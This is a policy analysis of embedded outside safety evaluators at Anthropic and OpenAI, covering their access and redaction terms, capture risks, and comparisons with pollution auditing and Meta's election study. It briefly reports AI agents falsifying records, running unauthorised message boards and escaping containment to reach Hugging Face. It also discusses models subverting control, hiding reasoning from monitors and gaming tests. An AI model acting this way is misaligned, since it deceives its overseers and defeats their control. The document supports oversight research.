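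Anthropic's payments to Accenture create a conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Four weeks later, Anthropic listed financial independence as one of the things it looks for in an evaluator. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also sells help with deploying AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. The sums are large for this field. Each company's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, almost three times the $71 million that METR raised in six months.

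METR takes no money from either company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted only free use of models, mostly to analyse data, for an assessment at Anthropic that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR held only one interview for its first review of Anthropic a year earlier.

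METR still saw less than an employee might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports will be better evidence of what METR's six staff can see.

Anthropic did give up an important power. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company could have vetoed METR's earlier reviews but cannot block the embedded team's conclusions. It can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). That power matters a great deal in practice, since Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence from the report in November. METR found it hard even to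 describe some of those redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

### Apollo's four months at OpenAI

Apollo has published unusually specific terms. Its subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control over it or its alignment, or those of its successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims:

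1. Training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not lead models to attempt it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Claims like these partly answer Ajeya Cotra's complaint that companies rarely say anything about risk that an outsider could clearly refute. A single clear case of attempted sabotage in OpenAI's internal logs would disprove the third claim. Apollo Research had proposed this approach in September. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) centres assessments on verifying or refuting developers' safety claims, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

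Confirming the claims will be much harder than refuting them. To support the third claim, Apollo needs to see enough of the logs to be fairly sure it has not missed an attempt. The fourth claim must also be true, because clean logs are weak evidence if a model can plan sabotage without leaving detectable reasoning.

Apollo will assess the claims in two stages. For the first, OpenAI promises to provide selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of changes to training. Apollo will also get access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, researchers who can explain the context, and tools and computing power for its own tests.

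How OpenAI selects this material could determine what Apollo finds. In August, METR learned that agents had falsified records, but only after OpenAI supplied far more transcripts than it had first selected. Apollo's report will be more convincing if Apollo can draw its own random samples.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

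The rule on employees' statements is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training. If Apollo's agreed access covered the monitoring records, it could look for a gap in them and publish what it found. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that Apollo had asked for an attestation and not received one, but perhaps not that a monitor had been off.

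There is a good argument for the rule, since employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But after its August investigation, METR could report employees' remarks about earlier unauthorised message boards, as long as it presented them only as things staff had said. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have had to confirm those remarks or get an attestation first. OpenAI can already redact secrets, so requiring evaluators to label unconfirmed statements clearly would have dealt with most of the problem while withholding less from the public.

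Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", has already proved useful. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from the group Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Readers will therefore know before the first report appears that if Apollo finds no problems, limited access may be the reason.

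### How the terms compare with what researchers recommended

Charnock and colleagues published their paper on embedded assessments in September, before most of these agreements. They could draw on two early examples, METR's work at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in the summer. Their seven design questions cover subject, sources of information, length, timing, terms, publication and escalation. The table combines length and timing.

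| Design question | Recommendation | Published arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | OpenAI's pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring |
| Sources of information | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Close to this for METR at Anthropic; selected resources at OpenAI |
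| Length and timing | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Ongoing at Anthropic, by Amodei's pledge; six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection settled in advance | OpenAI has protocols for scope, on-site security, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow redaction right | Two reports from Apollo; OpenAI can't remove findings for being unfavourable |
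| Escalation | A senior employee answers for the response; serious unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body | OpenAI has a protocol for oversight and disputes |

Apollo's terms on publication come close to the recommendations, except for the rule on employees' statements. The length of the engagement falls further short of them. An evaluator who stays for four months can't check whether the company later fixed a fault, or whether the fix works on its next model. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim approach where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, but they don't consider the two equivalent.

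Another gap is that none of the four agreements is mainly about the permissions and security controls that limit what internal agents can do, even though containment failures helped OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. METR's planned assessment of monitors should show whether OpenAI would notice an agent breaking out, but not whether it could stop one.

Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish its response to each assessment, listing the recommendations it will adopt and reporting on its progress. OpenAI did something similar after the outside review of its gpt-oss tests. Without such a response, an evaluator could publicly describe a serious weakness and never learn whether anyone had dealt with it. For the longer term, the paper recommends referring the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body if other safeguards have failed.

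### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that the company invited them voluntarily. But he argues that access to some of the resources researchers use, within an agreed scope, falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. To Mowshowitz, this looks like a retreat from that pledge to the weaker commitment in the accord. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

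The main reply is that these are pilots. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and even Apollo calls its work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. A company that has never hosted outsiders for months at a time may sensibly start with a limited subject and learn how to protect its secrets. Mowshowitz himself hopes the pilots will lead to what Altman promised.

Judging by the published terms, Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. An employee who becomes suspicious about a different training run can often ask a colleague about it, but METR can set its own priorities only within the run that OpenAI agreed to open. The narrowing of Apollo's pilot makes the reply less convincing. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing a date for the next phase and the access it will add.

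### What access does not settle

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI. An announcement that outside evaluators work inside a developer does not show whether its models are safe, and the evaluators' findings are only as reliable as their tests. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

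Tests by embedded evaluators are especially hard to repeat, because the evaluators may examine a checkpoint that the company never releases, using tools that work only on its systems. If Apollo and OpenAI later disagreed about such a test, no third group could rerun it to settle the matter unless OpenAI had kept the checkpoint and gave that group access. A requirement to preserve the models and data behind each published finding would help and would cost OpenAI little compared with the assessment itself.

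Embedded access can also improve the evidence. Cotra points out that when companies report good scores on alignment tests, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests. Someone who can inspect the training data can search it for tasks resembling the test, then run a new test that differs from those tasks. The access is valuable if evaluators can use it this way and publish the results, but much less so if they receive only summaries the company has prepared.

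### Getting too close

People who work inside a company may come to see its problems as the company does. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage. The team responsible explains that it is short of staff, that this kind of sabotage has never happened, and that it will close the gap next quarter. All of this may be true, but after hearing many reasonable explanations from people she likes, the evaluator may start to describe serious gaps as minor, while an outsider reading the same evidence would probably judge them more harshly.

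Gyges thinks METR was already too close to Anthropic before METR staff began working inside the company, and that it has too few people for the job. The six at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's roughly 35 employees, and METR has work at OpenAI too. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor works for a government and does not need the bank's permission to keep inspecting it.

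Gyges is right about authority, but this is a stronger argument against relying on METR alone than against embedding it. An outside evaluator avoids some of the social pressure but has to work with the documents the company sends. METR has also continued to criticise Anthropic. In November, a few weeks after the company announced the embedded team, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

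OpenAI's protocols require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to wait through a cooling-off period before taking certain other jobs. These rules deal better with job offers than with a gradual change of outlook. Rotating staff would help with the change of outlook, though new people would take time to learn the systems. Evaluators could also ask colleagues who have never worked at the company to review their drafts, if the company let those colleagues see enough of the evidence.

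### The security case for limits

Outside access can put a company's secrets at risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describe seven types of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what evaluators can observe
- tampering with it
- ways around its safeguards
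- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The report rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, ranging from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. A developer can use the ratings to protect the most dangerous kinds of access more heavily instead of refusing access altogether. The ratings are experts' judgements from workshops that included AI developers, not counts of actual leaks. Google supported the project, but the report is not a one-sided defence of developers. It also says that evaluators lack the information they need because developers restrict access over security fears.

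METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In one of them, in March, someone stole an access key for public AI models from an app that a METR researcher had put online with a faulty login. METR (2026) estimates that the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so much computing power, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert it. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key. The free credits therefore created a security weakness as well as the possible conflict of interest that critics usually discuss.

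In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left unpublished data accessible through a public website. The data included some outputs from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. After investigating with outside consultants, METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems.

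These near-misses support developers' caution about sending secrets to a small non-profit, but they are a weaker argument for showing evaluators less. Both incidents involved systems outside any developer's control, whereas embedded evaluators can work on the company's equipment in its offices. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues expect on-site work to allow stronger security than remote access. They acknowledge that on-site evaluators will also come across more secrets by accident, and suggest vetting the evaluators, supervising their work, keeping them away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take off site.

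Some security measures make evaluations worse. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, using a codename (METR, 2026). This limits leaks but also means that few colleagues can check the work. Close supervision at a developer could also weaken evaluations, because an employee may be reluctant to tell an evaluator about a problem while a manager listens, especially at OpenAI after the dismissals in October. Companies could protect files by recording what evaluators download, without listening to their interviews.

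### The four tests

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose groups that already knew how to examine frontier models, so these arrangements are not yet much evidence that access creates skill, though they will probably deepen it. Six people who spend months with a developer's risk team will learn how its safety work is done day to day, which regulators will also need to know. Accenture's programme may be a better test of whether access creates new experts, because an investment on that scale would presumably require training many new evaluators.

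As written, the terms give these evaluators better access for assessing safety claims than any other outsiders have had. METR's terms at Anthropic are the closest to an employee's. At OpenAI, the value of the access depends heavily on who selects the checkpoints and records, and Apollo's complaint is an early sign that this may be a problem.

Evaluators have gained freedom to publish conclusions the company dislikes, but they have less freedom to publish the evidence. Apollo can repeat what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has its own proof. Apollo also has the right to describe these limits, so readers can discount a reassuring conclusion when the company has withheld the evidence for it.

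The biggest weakness of these arrangements is still that evaluators could lose their access. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths, and OpenAI can decide not to renew them. Amodei's promise of ongoing access was unilateral, and Anthropic could withdraw it unilaterally too.

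## Evidence from other fields on reviewers who depend on those they review

Evaluators who could lose their access have reason to worry about offending developers, as METR acknowledged after its investigation at OpenAI. It is hard to tell how much this worry changes their reports, because nobody has an independent measure of the risk to compare them with. Researchers in other fields have sometimes had such a measure. For example, economists working in India repeated pollution auditors' measurements, so they could count the false reports.

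### How dependence can bend a review

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker (2021) argues that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies control. Because academics need those resources to study AI, she argues, the companies gain influence over what the public learns about their products. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented.

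Companies can influence research without censoring anyone, for instance by choosing which critics to support. Whittaker writes that technology companies fund and promote "their weakest critics", in a passage that Antonio Casilli, a professor in Paris, shared on a mailing list. Those critics may write exactly what they think, but the public will hear milder criticism than if someone else had chosen the critics. A developer that picks its own evaluators can have the same effect.

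Dependence can also change which questions researchers ask. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) draws lessons from the drug, tobacco and food industries, where researchers have studied the effects of company money for decades. It cites a research network sponsored by Coca-Cola and other food companies, which critics accused of promoting exercise over changes in diet as a remedy for obesity. A researcher can study exercise well and never examine the sponsor's product. AI academics told Bucknall and Trager that they chose projects to suit a developer's API, which is a similar influence, although nobody had paid them.

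Reviewers may also soften their conclusions without noticing. Heiss and Freiling attribute this to reciprocity, the tendency to feel obliged to return even a small gift. They cite a review of research on whether sugary drinks contribute to overweight and diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. This is strong evidence that funding predicts results, but weaker evidence about why, because companies may have sponsored scientists who already doubted the link, or study designs that were unlikely to find one.

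Fear of losing access may influence reviewers in a similar way to money. In July 2021, Facebook removed the accounts of researchers who were collecting political advertisements from the site against its rules. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* argues that platforms' power to withdraw access probably discourages some research and publication. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers either invite or pay AI evaluators, and control the terms in both cases.

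The argument about capture is plausible but hard to test, because a mild report may come from an evaluator who is afraid to offend or from one who looked hard and found little. Whittaker was also writing about academic research in general, two years before METR and the UK's AI institute existed in their present form. To find out whether dependence changes what reviewers report, researchers need to vary the dependence and check the reports against the truth.

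### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

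The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Ordinary plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

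The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two sides agreed | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
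| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, were unannounced. Staff from the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. These back-checks did not affect auditors' pay and never went to the regulator, so the researchers could use them to measure how dishonest auditors' reports normally were.

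Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. For particles in the air, they reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but 59 per cent of the back-checks exceeded it. They placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

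In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring more honest firms, and these firms evidently knew how to do a proper audit. If the result applies to AI, a developer's choice of a skilled and reputable evaluator is limited evidence that the evaluator will report everything it finds.

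About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably had this effect because the worst polluters had the most reason to fear penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

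Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments mattered, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They also argue that each change would be weak alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. Even the full package did not end false reporting, and two years may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

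### How far the trial applies to AI

The closest AI parallel is a review that the developer commissions and pays for, such as the audits that Illinois will require or Accenture's work at Anthropic. The Gujarat result does not mean these auditors will invent evidence, because Gujarat's audit market had many small firms competing on price, and Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with only a few firms. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

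They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. This is closer to AI evaluation because a credit rating is a judgement about an uncertain future. The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though, and a difference between two ratings does not show which was right.

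The trial's findings are harder to apply to METR because METR takes no fee from the companies it reviews. The trial offers no direct evidence about an evaluator whose main fear is losing access. Under Gujarat's law, plants that submitted no audit also risked closure and the loss of water and electricity, though about three in ten submitted nothing in a given year. The auditors were in a stronger position than METR in this respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI face no such penalty if they stop inviting METR.

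Back-checks would be the hardest part of the trial to copy in full. Two teams who sample the same pipe with the same instruments should get similar readings, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure the risk that a model would sabotage its developer, so two teams may disagree in good faith. If a regulator paid evaluators for matching a second team's conclusion, they might learn to predict that team's opinion instead of investigating the model.

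Some parts of an AI evaluation are still easy to back-check. A second team could rescore a random sample of test answers, recount the responses to a staff survey or search the logs for incidents that the first team missed. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it traced random messages and found how many transcripts it lacked. These checks would catch careless or selective reporting, but could not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

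Random assignment would need more adjustment because an AI evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems, whereas an auditor who has learned to sample factory water can do it at any factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors must first learn a client's books. A regulator could therefore assign an AI evaluator to a developer for several years, though the evaluator would have more time to grow close to the company's staff.

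### The Facebook and Instagram election study

The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election are a better comparison for METR, because they took no money from Facebook (now Meta) but depended on it for data. The company agreed in 2020 to work with 17 outside academics. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose the team. The founders of Social Science One, an initiative that arranges partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended Stroud and Tucker to the company.

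Meta funded the research but did not pay the academics. Tucker told the Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". The team also invited scrutiny of the arrangement. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer for about three years, attending 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews.

In *Science* in 2023, Michael Wagner judged the research from Meta's 2020 US election partnership with academics rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the study designs and made the final decisions on methods, interpretation and presentation of the results. They also persuaded Meta to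 hold back a public statement it had wanted to release before the papers.

Meta controlled the data. The academics could not analyse individual users' raw data on their own computers, because access required becoming temporary employees. Instead, they checked code and watched on shared screens while Meta's researchers ran analyses. Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test existing options, such as a chronological feed, but not invent new features that might reduce polarisation. The study could therefore examine what happened when users lost parts of Facebook's design, but not whether a better design was possible.

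Former Meta employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one incident that fits this description, a team asked for data on who followed whom and understood that it was unavailable. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another team was already using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

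Meta's researchers also influenced which results came out first. They recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they privately expected to show small effects. This order made practical sense because experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. But as a result, the first four papers, published in July 2023, were probably among the least damaging to Meta.

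According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement from Tucker's research centre, changes to the feeds strongly affected what people saw but did not sway their political attitudes. Meta presented the results as further evidence that its platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Columbia Journalism Review reports that officials at *Science*, Michael Wagner and some of the researchers thought Meta was overstating or mischaracterising some of the findings, and they could and did say so publicly.

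Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". By Michael Wagner's account, they mostly had intellectual independence, at least once the subject of a study was settled, but they did not have full operational independence because they needed Meta's staff to run their analyses.

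### A change during the experiment

A problem emerged later in one of the first four papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with the normal algorithmic feed. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm during the experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported these "break-glass" measures, as Meta called them, which were meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent around that time.

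Random assignment made Guess and colleagues' comparison fair for those three months. But readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation, when much of the protection may have come from the emergency version. Similarly, if a hospital improves its standard treatment halfway through a trial of a new drug, the trial can still compare the two accurately for those patients, but it will mislead a doctor whose hospital later goes back to the old treatment.

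It is unclear how much effect Meta's emergency measures had. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original paper, and the periods they compared did not match exactly. A surge in misinformation around the election could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that Meta had timed the changes to influence the study, and the company had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election.

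Guess and colleagues noted in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Heiss and Freiling report that, after the criticism, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that the changes could have affected their findings. This seems the right response, but the paper's general caveat was much less useful to readers than a statement that the algorithm had changed during the experiment would have been. The dispute has since widened to the rest of the project. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on Meta's categories made the findings harder to replicate.

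Meta had no duty to register changes to its product, although the academics had registered their plans before the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, 2025) argues that research on technology companies needs new safeguards as well as stronger versions of existing ones. A dated record of product changes would be an easy first step.

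Even a company with good intentions can mislead researchers who rely on it. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes an earlier Facebook dataset, released through Social Science One, that accidentally omitted nearly half of the company's US users. At least 110 researchers received the flawed data before getting a corrected version. The critics of the election study also relied on Meta, and by 2024 the company had gone two years without updating the dataset they used.

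These problems apply to AI evaluation too. During Apollo's four months at OpenAI, for example, the company could retrain a model or adjust a monitor for good reasons. If Apollo didn't know about the change, it might attribute an improvement to the wrong cause, or vouch for a safeguard that OpenAI later removed. Evaluators could ask for a log of changes to everything they test, and state in their reports whether they received it. They could also ask open questions, such as what other records exist.

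Meta's academic partners had more freedom to publish than METR has had, because Meta could block work for privacy or legal reasons but had no general right to redact commercially sensitive findings. METR, however, has at times seen much more of a company's internal reasoning. METR also has more to lose than the academics did if a company loses interest in working with it, because examining frontier developers is the core of its work. The academics had university posts and other subjects to study.

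### A legal claim to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers the data they need to study systemic risks, such as the spread of harmful misinformation. According to Heiss and Freiling, this covers posts and comments, user account information, and how platforms select content and test their algorithms. A national regulator decides who qualifies as a vetted researcher, so a platform cannot exclude critics by choosing friendlier partners.

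The law has been harder to use than this suggests. In February 2026, Heiss and Freiling cited findings from 2024 that many platforms interpreted the rules on eligibility and risk too narrowly, rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons, and documented their data poorly. One of the two papers they cited concerns public data, and the other responds to a consultation on the rules for internal data. The findings are good evidence that platforms resisted even modest requests, but they do not show how easily vetted researchers can now get internal records.

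Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, expect the resistance to continue because platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly. They recommend a strong oversight structure and winning support from the public, the media and a range of political groups. Michael Wagner suggested legal protection for platform employees who tell outside researchers how the company works. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, the same protection would be valuable to AI evaluators.

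An equivalent of Article 40 for AI would reduce evaluators' fear of losing access, because a developer could not lawfully shut them out for publishing an unwelcome result. But it would be harder to apply to tests of unreleased models than to social media data. A platform can copy records into a dataset and remove users' names, while an evaluator needs the developer to run the model, supply computing power and perhaps switch off its safeguards. A developer could obstruct the work by doing any of these slowly or badly while technically obeying the law. Developers would also have stronger security arguments than a social media company, since a stolen model could do far more damage than most stolen posts.

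The comparison works better for records that a developer already keeps. With a legal right to OpenAI's logs, for example, METR could have drawn its own sample of transcripts on its first visit. It could also have searched for incidents that the company had missed or not disclosed, without first persuading the company to invite it back.

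## Who the evaluators are, and whether there are enough for mandatory audits

A legal right to a developer's records is useful only if outsiders can understand them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and other legislatures may follow, but no source gives a count of the people who could do this work. Published staff numbers, budgets and careers give a rough idea of how many there are.

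### How many people review safety claims

The table separates organisations that review safety claims from those that mainly test models.

| Organisation | Role | Work so far | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Reviews claims | Anthropic's risk reports, four companies' internal agents, the Hugging Face attack | About 35 staff; commitments of around $71 million in six months |
| Apollo Research | Reviews claims | Four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models | Six people on this project |
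| Transluce | Reviews claims | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Accenture | Due to review claims | Anthropic's models and safeguards | Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly tests models | More than 30 frontier models by late 2025 | Roughly $80 million a year |
| US government AI centre | Mainly tests models | Security of ChatGPT agent, Chinese open-weight models | $10 million a year |
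| ActiveFence | Tests models | Over 9,700 prompts for Amazon | More than 150 experts, including content moderators |
| AVERI | Sets standards | Proposals for how audits should work | $13 million sought for 14 staff over two years |

Miles Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute, AVERI, mainly aims to make audits possible and give companies reasons to accept them, rather than to do the audits itself. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

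METR's 35 staff include people who build tests or run the organisation, and six of them work inside Anthropic. Apollo adds six people, and Transluce, Redwood Research and the government institutes add unknown numbers. In total, probably a few dozen people outside the companies have reviewed the evidence behind a frontier developer's safety claim, but this is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

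There are also no published figures for how long reviewers take to train or how many leave each year to work for a developer. The most useful missing figure for judging structured access is how many reviewers started out with research credits or in a red-teaming network. If many did, there would be much stronger evidence that structured access creates independent experts.

Many more people with relevant skills work for the developers. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. That is about 37 times METR's staff. Not all of them could review a safety argument, but if even a small fraction changed jobs, the pool of independent evaluators would be much larger.

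### Shared networks and shared views

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training for *Going pro?*. Kalkar and colleagues cite their work for the finding that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and contractors. Fifteen interviews can't show how large the workforce is, but the finding fits the staff numbers above.

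The same overlap exists among the people who write the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for how audits should work, lists three people from METR, two from Apollo and one from Transluce among its authors. Four of them also co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. Kalkar and colleagues name seven authors for the AEF-1 standard, four of whom also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. It is normal for experts to write a new field's standards, but agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than agreement between documents whose authors had no such ties.

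Kalkar and colleagues quote Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and companies' employees. The two groups often know the same people and think about AI risk in similar ways. Bogen and her co-authors worry about an intellectual "monoculture", which could weaken scrutiny even if every evaluator were honest and well paid.

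Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because a monitor reads the model's reasoning. Three evaluators who trained in the same research community might all test whether the model can hide its reasoning, and none might ask whether the night staff have the authority to shut the model down. Hiring a fourth evaluator from that community would not help much, but a former hospital safety inspector might ask about the night staff.

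There is little direct evidence of how much this narrows real reviews. METR has found serious faults in Anthropic's reasoning even though METR staff have ties to the company, so shared views don't prevent all criticism. They are more likely to keep reviewers from considering some topics at all, and readers can't detect that from published reviews. Someone could test this by giving the same safety report to a team from the existing network and a team from outside it, then comparing the questions they ask.

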